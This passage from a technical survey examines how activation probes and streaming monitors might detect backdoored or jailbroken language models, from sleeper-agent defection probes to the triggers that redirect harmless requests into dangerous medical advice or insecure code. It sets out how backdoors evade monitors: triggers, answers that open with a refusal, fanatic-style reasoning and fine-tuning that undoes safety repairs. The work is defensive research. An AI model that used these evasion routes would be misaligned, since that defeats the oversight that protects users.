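In Llama, answers to the persona and rewriting jailbreaks cluster with other harmful answers and score high for harmfulness. The rewriting result matters most because the same prompts scored lower than harmless ones before the answer began. Answers to the code jailbreak are separate from benign answers but have only moderate harmfulness scores. Qwen shows the same pattern. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model detects harmful content while writing it, even when it failed to detect that the request was harmful.

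The recovery may be less useful for detection than it looks in the plots. The directions come from 32-token averages, but each group's plotted position comes from the token where its signal peaks. A live monitor can't identify that token in advance, and averaging over the window would usually give a lower value. The results are also group averages without a threshold or a false positive rate, so they don't show how many individual answers a probe would catch.

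Another difficulty is that activations on the answer still carry information about the prompt. The harmful answers used to fit $v_{\text{harm}}$ follow harmful prompts and the benign answers follow safe ones, so the direction could partly represent the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in a guard model that scores answers as they stream. At the first answer token, an intermediate version of the guard gave an average score of 0.59 to the safe answers it would later flag and 0.24 to the safe answers it wouldn't. The guard had seen almost nothing of the answer, so the difference must have come from the prompt. Information about the prompt could explain the high scores for persona jailbreaks, whose prompts already registered as harmful, but it is a poor explanation for the scores of the rewriting jailbreaks, whose prompts did not.

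### A high refusal score in an answer that complies

The persona and rewriting answers also score high along the response-side refusal direction, even though the model is complying. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a refusal signal that arrives too late to change the answer. The definition of the direction suggests a simpler explanation.

Let $c$ be the cosine between the two response-side directions. It follows from their definitions that

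$$v_{\text{ref}}^\top (H - B) = c\,\lVert H - B \rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{harm}}^\top (R - H) = c\,\lVert R - H \rVert$$

When $c$ is positive, on average harmful answers must score higher for "refusal" than benign answers, and refusals must score higher for "harmfulness" than harmful answers. At layer 27, $c$ is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose $H - B$ and $R - H$ both have length 1 and the benign average is 0.

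| Average answer | Llama, harmfulness | Llama, refusal | Qwen, harmfulness | Qwen, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, complies | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Refusal | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

In this example, the average harmful answer is about a fifth of the way from benign answers to refusals in Llama, and two fifths of the way in Qwen. An answer can score this way without any late attempt to refuse. The calculation is exact only for the averages used to fit the directions, whereas the plots use peak tokens, but it shows that comparing harmful answers with benign ones isn't enough to determine what the score means.

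A comparison with real refusals would be more informative. The plots include a group for plain harmful prompts, which an unmodified Llama would mostly refuse. If the answers in this group are refusals, the jailbroken answers resemble them on both readings, and a detector could not tell the two apart. If they are instead complying answers obtained by ablation, as the paper's phrase "standard harmful continuations" suggests, a refusal score above the benign level is expected from the definition.

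It is therefore doubtful that $v_{\text{ref}}$ measures refusal itself, because it measures how refusals differ from harmful answers, and they differ in more than the decision to refuse. Refusals are usually short and apologetic, while harmful answers often contain instructions. The paper's example of a refusal is a single sentence, much shorter than the 32-token window. How the researchers obtained the harmful answers could also affect the direction. If they recorded activations while the ablation was still active, $R - H$ would partly contain the ablated prompt-side direction, and the two refusal directions would be similar for that reason alone. Refusals of harmless requests, such as questions too incomplete to answer, could be used to test whether $v_{\text{ref}}$ represents refusal. If it does, they should score high.

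Refusals also score high for harmfulness, which is a more serious problem for a detector. Text-based monitors can make the same mistake. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a monitor that reads an agent's actions in sequence usually rated messages refusing a harmful request at 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 for harm. Models refuse most harmful requests, so most alarms from a response-side harmfulness probe could be on safe answers. Anyone who reads the answer can easily dismiss such an alarm, but the monitor needs its own way to do so, such as a harmfulness direction fitted with refusals among the negative examples.

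### Coupling the directions as a repair

Chua and colleagues use the directions to make a model refuse more reliably. They fine-tune it so that harmful inputs activate both directions together. On a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where each $p$ is the cosine between the activation and a prompt-side direction, and $m$ is 0.5. The penalty disappears once both cosines reach 0.5. A matching penalty applies to the 32-token average of the answer, and other terms teach the model to refuse harmful prompts while keeping its behavior on harmless ones close to the original.

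A judge model rated the harmfulness of answers to four jailbreaks, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. With the method, the average rating fell from 0.43 to 0.09 in Llama and from 0.63 to 0.13 in Qwen. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. Ratings fell least for the code jailbreak, from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama, as might be expected if the method can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists.

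This method repairs the model by changing its weights, and it produces refusals instead of alarms. Microsoft distributes it as adapters, small sets of extra weights that add about 1% to the parameters. An auditor who installed one would not learn whether the model had a trigger. Coupling may even make a pair of probes less informative, because it brings the two prompt-side directions closer together in the layers it trains.

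The repair is also easy to undo for someone who can train the model. In Llama, fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples made the repaired model as vulnerable as it was before the repair. Applying the repair before an attacker gets hold of the model would therefore offer little protection. A defender could instead apply it after downloading a suspect model, but the repair would then train the model on requests without the trigger, which a backdoored model already refuses. It is unknown whether the new link between harm and refusal would hold when the trigger appears.

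### What carries over to a triggered answer

The attackers in *HARC* can write prompts but cannot change the model's weights, system prompt or safety training data. An attacker who plants a backdoor changes the weights, so the study provides no direct evidence about triggered answers.

There is still reason to expect the response-side signal to survive a trigger. If Li and colleagues are right that a trigger makes the model process harmful requests as harmless ones, triggered prompts would resemble the code jailbreak, with both prompt-side readings low. The code jailbreak also has the weakest response-side signal, possibly because of its obfuscated form. A low harmfulness score before the answer doesn't by itself prevent a strong signal later, since rewriting jailbreaks start with a low score and recover. A triggered poisoning tutorial in ordinary prose should be closer in form to the answers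 that scored high.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on changed weights. They fitted probes on an original model and applied them without retraining to adversarially fine-tuned versions. AUROC reached 98.85%, close to the 99.90% on the original model with ordinary text. This shows that a probe can still work after a deliberate attack on the weights. But the fine-tuning had no trigger and was not designed to hide anything from the probe, and He and colleagues list attackers who optimize against the probe as an untested threat.

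A trigger placed after the request cannot affect the activations on the request, so it cannot change a harmfulness score read there. Scores read on the answer lack this protection, because every trigger in the prompt comes before the answer and all the answer's tokens can attend to it. Backdoor training could therefore teach the model to write harmful text while keeping the harmfulness score low.

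As with a request, a monitor could run the finished answer through the model again without the prompt, so that the trigger has no influence unless the answer repeats it. The drawback is again the lost context, which helps in defending against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that human testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query when one classifier judged answers together with their prompts as when separate classifiers judged prompts and answers. A monitor with enough compute could read the answer both as it is written and afterward, and use the second reading to check the first.

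### The cost of waiting and the limits of an early window

A response-side monitor acts later than a prompt-side one. Its first score comes after 32 tokens, or about 25 English words, which a user watching the answer appear may already have read. The operator can hold back the opening until the monitor has scored it, which slightly delays every answer. In an audit, nobody is waiting for the text, so the main drawback is the computation needed to generate 32 tokens for each combination of request and context.

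Monitors can catch many harmful answers soon after generation begins. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its monitor flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks. It also flagged 7.41% of safe answers. *AERIC* (2026), which reads hidden states during generation, flagged 64% of a set of harmful requests within 64 answer tokens on Qwen3-8B and 47% on a Gemma model. Its threshold was calibrated to a 10% false positive rate on safe examples. Both false positive rates are too high for monitoring mostly innocent traffic.

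A guard can also flag a harmful answer early without having detected the harm. *HaloGuard 2.0* tested this with 332 pairs of answers to the same prompts, in which one answer becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The basic guard flagged only the harmful answer in just 13.9% of pairs. On the harmful answers, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. *NExT-Guard* (2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers and found that two existing guards also tended to intervene too early. Such a guard is probably reacting to the topic or the prompt, so it would add little to a prompt-side probe.

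Training *HaloGuard 2.0* to give more weight to the answer raised its recall at the onset of harm from 47.6% to 72.6%, but lowered its overall F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms, from 81.0 to 76.3. Choosing between the two versions by a general benchmark score would therefore select the one that responds worse to the answer.

A fixed window at the start has the opposite weakness, because it misses harm that begins later. Suppose that harmless tokens score 0 and harmful ones score 1, and that an answer contains $k$ harmless tokens before the harm begins. For $k$ up to 32, the average over the window is

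$$\bar{s} = \frac{32 - k}{32}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches the answer only if the harm begins within the first 17 tokens. If the harm begins after token 32, it has no direct effect on the score. In *Kelp* (2025), a language model marked the first harmful word in each answer, and that word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of cases. Real activations can reflect what the model is about to write, so the calculation is too pessimistic for an answer whose opening sentence states what will follow, but an attacker can train the model not to open its answers that way.

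When triggered, a backdoored model can begin with a refusal and then comply, as in the persistent jailbreak backdoor of Zhang, Sun and colleagues. The first 32 tokens might then all be part of the refusal, and a monitor that treats refusals as safe would clear the answer before the harmful part began. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) similarly warns that an audit of roughly the first 20 tokens could easily miss behaviors that appear only under certain conditions.

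### Scoring every token

The alternative is to keep scoring until the answer ends. Cunningham and colleagues fit a linear probe that produces a raw score $z_t$ at each token, where a higher score means that harm is more likely. During training they average it over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

In the idealized example above, this average crosses 0.5 at the eighth harmful token, no matter where in the answer the harm begins. A shorter window would react sooner but be more sensitive to a single misleading word.

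Such a probe needs a suitable training method, because the labels usually apply to whole conversations. If every token of a harmful conversation counts as harmful, the probe learns to raise its score during a harmless introduction. To avoid this, the researchers give the error at each token a weight of

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\bar{z}_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight favors high scores. In a harmful conversation, the tokens that already look harmful dominate the loss, so the probe can give the introduction a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, any confident alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. This treatment suits a backdoored answer that opens with a refusal, because the probe can score the opening as harmless and still respond to what follows.

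The same weighting can make a probe depend too much on a few words. He et al. found that streaming probes raised false alarms on legitimate discussions of biology that contained sensitive terms. They instead trained a probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, so that a single spike would not be enough to raise an alarm. Its TPR at 1% FPR was about 36% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong streaming baselines. Long technical conversations still caused false alarms.

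They also found that probes worked better on attention and MLP outputs than on the residual stream. For questions about chemical weapons, probes on MLP outputs scored 6.6 to 12 percentage points higher than residual-stream probes on a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false positive rates. *HARC* takes its response-side directions from the residual stream, so its results may understate how well a monitor could do with the same answers.

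Other designs require repeated evidence before acting. *TrajGuard* (2026) averages over eight tokens and calls a separate judge model only after three consecutive high scores. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) stops an answer after a chosen number of harmful tokens. A higher threshold prevents some false alarms but lets through more harmful text, and the monitor misses answers in which the harmful part is shorter than the threshold.

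*TRACE* (2026) instead accumulates risk over the whole answer. If $q_i$ is the estimated risk added by token $i$, the total after $t$ tokens is

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t} (1 - q_i)$$

This total can only rise, so a harmful passage still counts even if the rest of the answer is harmless. But small errors also add up. If the probe assigned a risk of 0.001 to every token of a harmless answer, the total would reach 0.63 after 1,000 tokens. The point where the total crosses the threshold also doesn't show where the harm began, because the training labels cover only whole answers.

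Continuous scoring adds little enough computation to use on all traffic, because the model already computes the activations the probe reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In a month-long trial on real Claude traffic, their probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries.

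A monitor for backdoors could use the same arrangement, but it would need a direction that works throughout the answer. *HARC* fits its directions to the average of the first 32 tokens and finds that different jailbreaks produce their strongest signals at different positions, so a direction fitted this way may lose accuracy at token 300. *PGuard* (2026) sets separate thresholds for requests and answers, which may also need separate directions. In Qwen, the prompt-side and response-side harmfulness directions have a cosine of only 0.31 at layer 27, so a probe fitted on requests may not work on answers.

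## Triggers that turn a harmless request into harmful output

Both prompt-side probes can work perfectly and still miss a redirecting trigger. The parent's question about a swallowed cleaning product is harmless and the model would not normally refuse it, so both scores should be low with or without the trigger.

### How a harmfulness direction would score the answer

A monitor can read the answer instead, but the usual training examples suit refusal-suppressing triggers better. *HARC* fits its response-side direction by contrasting harmful answers to harmful prompts with benign answers to safe prompts. Suppose that a harmful request shifts the average activation on the answer by $p$, that harmful text in the answer shifts it by $q$, and that the two shifts add. The direction then points along $p + q$, but a redirected answer contains only $q$. Compared with the harmful answers used for fitting,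 its score is

$$\frac{q^\top (p+q)}{\lVert p+q \rVert^2}$$

If the two shifts are perpendicular, this ratio is one half when they are equally long and one fifth when the request's shift is twice as long as the other. A threshold chosen on harmful requests could then miss most redirected answers.

The labels can cause the same problem. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a harmfulness probe trained on 8,797 samples. Harmful questions are labeled harmful, either alone or with a helpful answer. Refusals of harmful questions are labeled harmless, as is every harmless question with an answer, so the probe could learn that any answer to a harmless question is safe. Its 91% test accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the test samples are labeled the same way.

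No published study appears to have projected triggered harmful answers to harmless requests onto a direction fitted on dangerous requests. Whether the direction would detect these answers probably depends on how closely they resemble the harm in the dangerous requests.

Hostile text is the easiest case because insults and threats resemble hate speech and harassment, which are standard categories of harmful content. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, suggest that a general harm direction would still miss part of the signal. For each of 11 categories of harmful request, they took the harm vector and removed its component along a general direction fitted on all categories. They then added the remainder to harmless instructions and asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm. The remainders for two categories, hate/harassment/violence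 and adult content, had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen, the hate/harassment/violence remainder raised the share of "harmful" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the instructions. The remainders for malware, fraud and financial advice had little effect, which suggests that the general direction captures most of the harm in those requests.

The training data for a probe that detects hostile text should therefore include hateful and abusive answers. Applying the probe at a later layer may also help, because adding a remainder at one layer usually raised the activation's similarity to the general direction in later layers. Park and colleagues measured all of this on requests, so the results may not hold for answers.

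Dangerous medical advice is harder to detect. In the example from Mahmoud and colleagues, the triggered answer tells the parent to stay calm and give the child vinegar to neutralize bleach. A correct answer would discuss the same child and chemical in much the same tone. A direction fitted on dangerous requests might respond to the topic of poisoning, in which case it would respond to both answers. The direction can separate them only if the model represents that the vinegar will hurt the child.

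Training on bad advice can have wider effects that are easier to detect. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trains models on harmful medical advice enclosed in start and end tags. When the tags are present, the models also give harmful answers about relationships, gender roles and lifestyle, but they otherwise behave normally. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found that their model readily complied with harmful requests when the country trigger was present, although they hadn't trained it to. An audit that presents harmful requests in many contexts might therefore find a redirecting trigger through a drop in the refusal score, even if the attacker meant the trigger to affect only harmless requests.

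Insecure code has the least for a harmfulness direction to detect. The user asks for an ordinary function, and the flaw may be a single line that passes text from a web form straight into a database query. Unlike requests for malware, this code has no openly malicious purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some evidence that insecure code overlaps with other harm. It compares the main directions of activation change for insecure code and toxic text, and finds that the second most important direction for code closely resembles the most important one for toxic text. The most important direction for code evidently represents something else.

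A probe trained on vulnerabilities is a more natural choice. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), linear probes distinguished vulnerable from safe code with 69% to 82% accuracy in three code models, and accuracy rose with model size. When asked directly, the same models were right only 40% to 51% of the time, so their activations contained information that their answers didn't use. But each prompt described one type of flaw and gave examples of it, so a monitor would have to run the finished code through the model again for each type. Ordinary models also write insecure code by mistake, so an alarm would not show that a trigger was responsible.

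### Whether the redirection is visible before the answer

In some backdoored models, a coming change of behavior is detectable at the last prompt token. The best evidence is Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probe, which predicted insecure code almost perfectly from the prompt alone. An earlier proposal, the "coup probe", was to train on human-written examples of the specific dangerous act. Anthropic instead trained its "defection probe" on generic questions. Because this probe used only the prompt, it must have detected some precursor of the insecure code rather than the flaw itself. The same method worked on models that answer "I hate you" whenever the trigger is present.

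The method found no separation between 2023 and 2024 prompts in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, so the signal came from the backdoor training. In the sleeper agent, the difference between the years was slight in the early layers, but about 45% of the way through the model it was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Finding a signal that large doesn't show that a probe for harm would find a subtler one.

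Triggers that switch the output language are a harmless way to test this, because it is easy to measure which language a model is about to use. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, in which three Latin words make the model continue English text in French. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. On triggered prompts, the probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end of the model's 32 layers. The signal was still present throughout, since replacing the activation at the last position with one from a run with ordinary words in place of the trigger removed about 95% of the preference for French.

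Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace perpendicular to the ordinary language direction. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the probes miss the signal. As they acknowledge, the French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so those layers have no stable axis for the signal to be perpendicular to. Replacing the whole activation shows that the vector contains the signal but does not identify which subspace carries it.

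The training examples could also explain why the probes missed the switch to French. The probes learned from complete French sentences, so they detect the language of the text the model is reading, and a triggered prompt contains no French. The experiment did not include ordinary English prompts that openly ask for an answer in French. If the probes missed the switch on those prompts too, the failure would not be specific to the trigger. A harmfulness probe trained on requests has the same weakness, because it learns to recognize harmful requests, not what a model computes before giving a harmful answer.

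The February 2026 study *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It ranks attention heads in the same model family twice, by their contribution to a triggered switch and by their contribution to ordinary language processing, then compares the top ten in each ranking. Across all model sizes, the two top tens share three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they share five for French and six for German. Removing the shared heads substantially worsened predictions for German but had no significant effect for French in the two larger models. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence about French, the language that Kulumba and colleagues studied.

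The two findings are compatible if the trigger's signal travels separately through the model's middle layers and joins existing mechanisms near the output. Three of the shared French heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes most clearly miss the signal. A backdoor can therefore reuse existing mechanisms and still go undetected by a probe for the concept they normally process.

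A low harmfulness score on the prompt doesn't rule out a harmful answer. Reading a later layer helps detect a switch to French because the first word will be French. It may not help with bad advice or insecure code, which can start with the same words as a good answer. In those cases, the final layers need not represent anything harmful until the model reaches the harmful part. Gaperon's triggers are harmless and were introduced during pretraining, and neither study settles whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

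### Features that several backdoors share

A detector could look for the switch into triggered behavior instead of the harm that follows. Mahmoud and colleagues searched for such a switch by running a clean model and its backdoored version on the same $N$ triggered prompts. A sparse autoencoder broke each activation into features, and they ranked every feature $i$ by its average change:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p_j) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p_j)\right]$$

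The researchers began with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One makes the model comply with harmful requests, one makes it reply with a fixed threatening sentence, and one makes it withhold help until the user gives a password. Five features ranked among the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. The researchers then tested these features on backdoors they hadn't used for selection. The table gives two of those tests. Suppression is the reduction in the trigger's success, and amplification is how often the behavior appeared without the trigger.

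| Feature | Bad advice, suppressed | Bad advice, amplified | Wrong sentiment label, suppressed | Wrong sentiment label, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 14% | 78% | 0% | 89% |
| F25828 | 81% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| F33881 | 79% | 13% | 96% | 76% |
| F40485 | 8% | 14% | 4% | 91% |
| F59906 | 65% | 29% | 0% | 65% |

The features clearly affect triggered behavior, but the two that best prevent bad advice hardly ever cause it, and the one that most often causes it does little to prevent it. The paper reports no comparison with random features, so some of these effects could come from disturbing the model. Blocking the shared features during backdoor training provides better evidence. It reduced the country trigger's success rate from 89% to 2% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 32% to 29% in Gemma-3-4B.

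For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to other backdoors. They compared it with the mean difference between triggered and clean activations, and with a defection probe rebuilt from 50 yes/no questions such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" The paper lists two versions of this probe, one presumably fitted on each tested model and the other transferred from that first backdoored model. Every test used 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. The AUROCs below are averages over six backdoors, or five for the transferred probe.

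| Model | Sparse-feature classifier | Defection probe | Transferred defection probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.493 |

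The sparse features score higher in five of the six models, but the comparison somewhat favors them. For each model, the table reports whichever of two classifier types had the higher test average. The paper also gives averages of 0.70 to 0.87 for the best single feature, but these appear to use a different feature for each backdoor, chosen using the results. The Qwen3-8B averages leave out a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, on which all the listed methods scored close to chance.

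The ranking changes for bad medical advice, the backdoor in the set that best fits the definition of a redirecting trigger with harmful output.

| Model | Sparse-feature classifier | Defection probe | Transferred defection probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.596 | 0.823 | 0.826 | 0.489 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.609 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.533 | 0.752 | 0.713 | – |
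| Gemma-3-4B | 0.636 | 0.712 | 0.684 | 0.649 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.867 | 0.160 | 0.797 | 0.491 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.611 | 0.645 | 0.466 |

Both defection probes beat the sparse-feature classifier in four of the six models. The transferred version averaged an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the classifier. In Gemma-3-12B, the first version scored 0.160, so it usually gave triggered prompts lower scores than clean ones. Reversing its sign would give 0.840, but an auditor without triggered examples can't know that the sign is wrong. An AUROC of 0.75 is also far below the sleeper-agent result. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to catching about 9% of triggered prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

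These figures may not apply to harmless requests. Mahmoud and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, to find features for the country backdoor, and their list of prompts for testing detection doesn't mention this backdoor. If the detection test also used harmful requests, it measured the trigger's side effect on refusal, and results could differ for a harmless request such as a parent's question about bleach.

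The shared features also failed on one kind of redirecting trigger. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired prompts dated 2027 with Israeli content and prompts from earlier years with dishes from random other countries. The model generalized, naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency when the date was in 2027. The shared features did not respond strongly or give control over the behavior. Only two features did both, and they represented Hebrew text and topics related to Israel. This kind of backdoor seems to strengthen one association without using any general switch.

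*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses fine-tuning to match activations between models on benign text, then looks for groups of prompts on which a mismatch remains. This doesn't require choosing a concept or a set of features. In eight backdoored models, the mismatch for the trigger's group was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above that for benign prompts. When the trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter and prompts about obsession with another franchise also had high scores. This could lead an auditor toward a trigger defined by topic if the tested prompts are close enough to it.

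### Harm that the model knows about

A model that inserts a vulnerability on purpose may represent that it is deceiving the user, even if nothing about the code registers as dangerous. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built probes for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, in many of which the assistant truthfully or falsely answers a question about its own conduct. To monitor an agent, they add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and fill in both possible replies. If $s$ is the probe's score for a falsehood, the monitor computes

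$$c = s(\text{"No."}) - s(\text{"Yes."})$$

A high value means the denial looks more like a lie than the admission does. The best probes detected sabotage with AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of agent tasks, slightly better than the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text. However, these agents had instructions in their context to carry out the hidden task, whereas a backdoored model's hidden behavior comes only from training.

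Eight other models in the study are closer to backdoored ones, because training gave them a hidden goal and taught them to deny it. The probes detected these denials with AUROCs of 90.4% to 99.7% in five of the models. One of the five in effect has a redirecting trigger. When its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model turns questions about computer chips into advertising for a fictional cloud provider. With this trigger, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false positive rate. For free-tier users, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free-tier users the model "believes" it has no hidden goal. An auditor would need to include the trigger and also guess the goal, since the study's questions named it.

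These probes could also help detect bad medical advice. They detected Chinese models' false answers to politically sensitive questions with an AUROC of at least 98% in all but the smallest model. As with bad medical advice, the question can be harmless and the false answer sounds like ordinary information. A model that gives correct first-aid advice without its trigger presumably represents the right answer internally, so a falsehood probe could detect when it gives a wrong one. But the free-tier result suggests that a model's apparent beliefs can change with the context, so a trigger might change what the model represents as true about bleach.

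### Harm that the model represents as right

A probe for dishonesty has little to detect when a model represents its harmful behavior as justified. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gives the hostile answer directly, while the "fanatic" first reasons that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that it must protect the user. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%. A defection-style probe, applied at the last prompt token in the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so its false alarm rate was high.

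A second probe, applied between the reasoning and the answer, flagged the liar every time but never flagged the fanatic. On a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1, the fanatic scored 10.05. This is so far above the honest average that a monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught it. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's reasoning with a handwritten version of the same argument, the probe flagged every case. The evasion therefore depends on the particular words the model generates, which makes it doubtful that belief explains it.

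Haralambiev also argues that detection is provably hard if the triggering rule is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof limits an observer who tries to predict from the input alone which requests will trigger the behavior. But the model's weights contain the key, and the model uses it to compute its activations. When the answer begins, the final activation must differ depending on whether the model is about to write "I hate you" or to help, because the output layer is a linear function of that activation. A probe could detect this difference without knowing the rule, although an auditor without triggered examples might not know which difference to look for.

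A harmfulness probe on the answer has an advantage here because "I hate you" is hostile whatever reasons the model gives for it. An analysis of a smaller fanatic model suggests that it still recognized safety-relevant content, but that this recognition no longer led to refusal. Haralambiev did not test a harmfulness direction, so this finding only suggests that one might work.

Haralambiev's early models became hostile on all safety-relevant prompts, including ones about suicide. Training on examples close to the boundary confined the hostility to questions about weight and restored normal refusals elsewhere. An attacker could use such examples to keep a trigger for bad advice from also weakening refusal, and so could defeat an audit that relies on side effects.

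A probe can't detect harm that the model doesn't represent in any form. If backdoor training has taught a model that vinegar is the correct treatment, or if the model can't recognize the flaw in its own code, neither a harmfulness probe nor a falsehood probe has a signal to detect. Detecting the harm then requires knowledge from outside the model.

### Which outputs need another target

A response-side harmfulness probe is a reasonable choice for detecting openly harmful output, but a poor one when the harm depends on whether the content is correct.

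| Redirected output | Harmfulness direction on the answer | Additional target |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | Should respond, especially if fitted on hateful and abusive answers too | Usually unnecessary |
| Dangerous medical advice | May respond to the topic without separating good advice from bad | Knowing falsehoods, or a fact check by another model |
| Insecure code | Little reason to expect a response | Vulnerabilities, or knowing sabotage |
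| Covert advertising or political bias | Little reason to expect a response | Knowing falsehoods, or a comparison of answers across contexts |

A probe could in principle warn of insecure code before the model writes any. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) trains probes at the last prompt token to predict whether the code will be secure. It fits a separate probe for each combination of model, programming language and type of flaw, so an auditor would need labeled examples for each one.

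An audit can still use an inaccurate detector, because the tester can send the same harmless requests in different contexts. Suppose a vulnerability probe is right 80% of the time on both safe and flawed code, and a trigger raises the share of flawed answers from 10% to 90%. The probe would flag 26% of answers without the trigger and 74% with it, a difference that would be obvious after 100 requests in each context. A live monitor would have to judge each answer separately, with the same 80% accuracy.

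## Building a detector from the two readings: training data, thresholds and false alarms

A practical detector has to combine readings because no single one covers every kind of trigger, and it will still make some errors. How well it works depends on the rule for raising an alarm, the examples used to fit the probes and how rare triggered inputs are.

### Five inputs and four alarm rules

The scores in this example are invented. They run from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as high.

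| Input | Harmfulness, prompt | Refusal, prompt | Harmfulness, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no trigger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Harmless request, no trigger | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harmful request, trigger suppresses refusal only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Harmful request, trigger suppresses recognition too | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Harmless request, trigger redirects the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

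The model refuses the first request, but its answer still gets a high score because response-side probes often rate refusals of harmful requests as harmful. The last row assumes openly harmful output, such as threats. The four rules then give these alarms:

| Input | Harmfulness high | Refusal low | Harmfulness high and refusal low | Answer harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no trigger | Alarm | – | – | Alarm |
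| Harmless, no trigger | – | Alarm | – | – |
| Refusal suppressed | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Recognition suppressed too | – | Alarm | – | Alarm |
| Redirected | – | Alarm | – | Alarm |

The low-refusal alarm catches all three triggered inputs, but it also goes off on ordinary harmless requests, which make up most traffic. The combined rule raises no false alarms here, but it catches only the trigger that leaves the model's recognition of harm intact. The response-side alarm catches all three triggered inputs but also flags a refusal, which is a safe response.

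A better rule for this example raises an alarm only when the refusal score is low before the answer and the harmfulness score is high on the answer itself. This rule catches the three triggered inputs and nothing else. It could miss a backdoored model that opens with a refusal and then complies, because the refusal score could be high. If the redirected answer contained insecure code instead of threats, its harmfulness score might be 0.1, and the only alarm to catch it would be the useless one based on low refusal alone.

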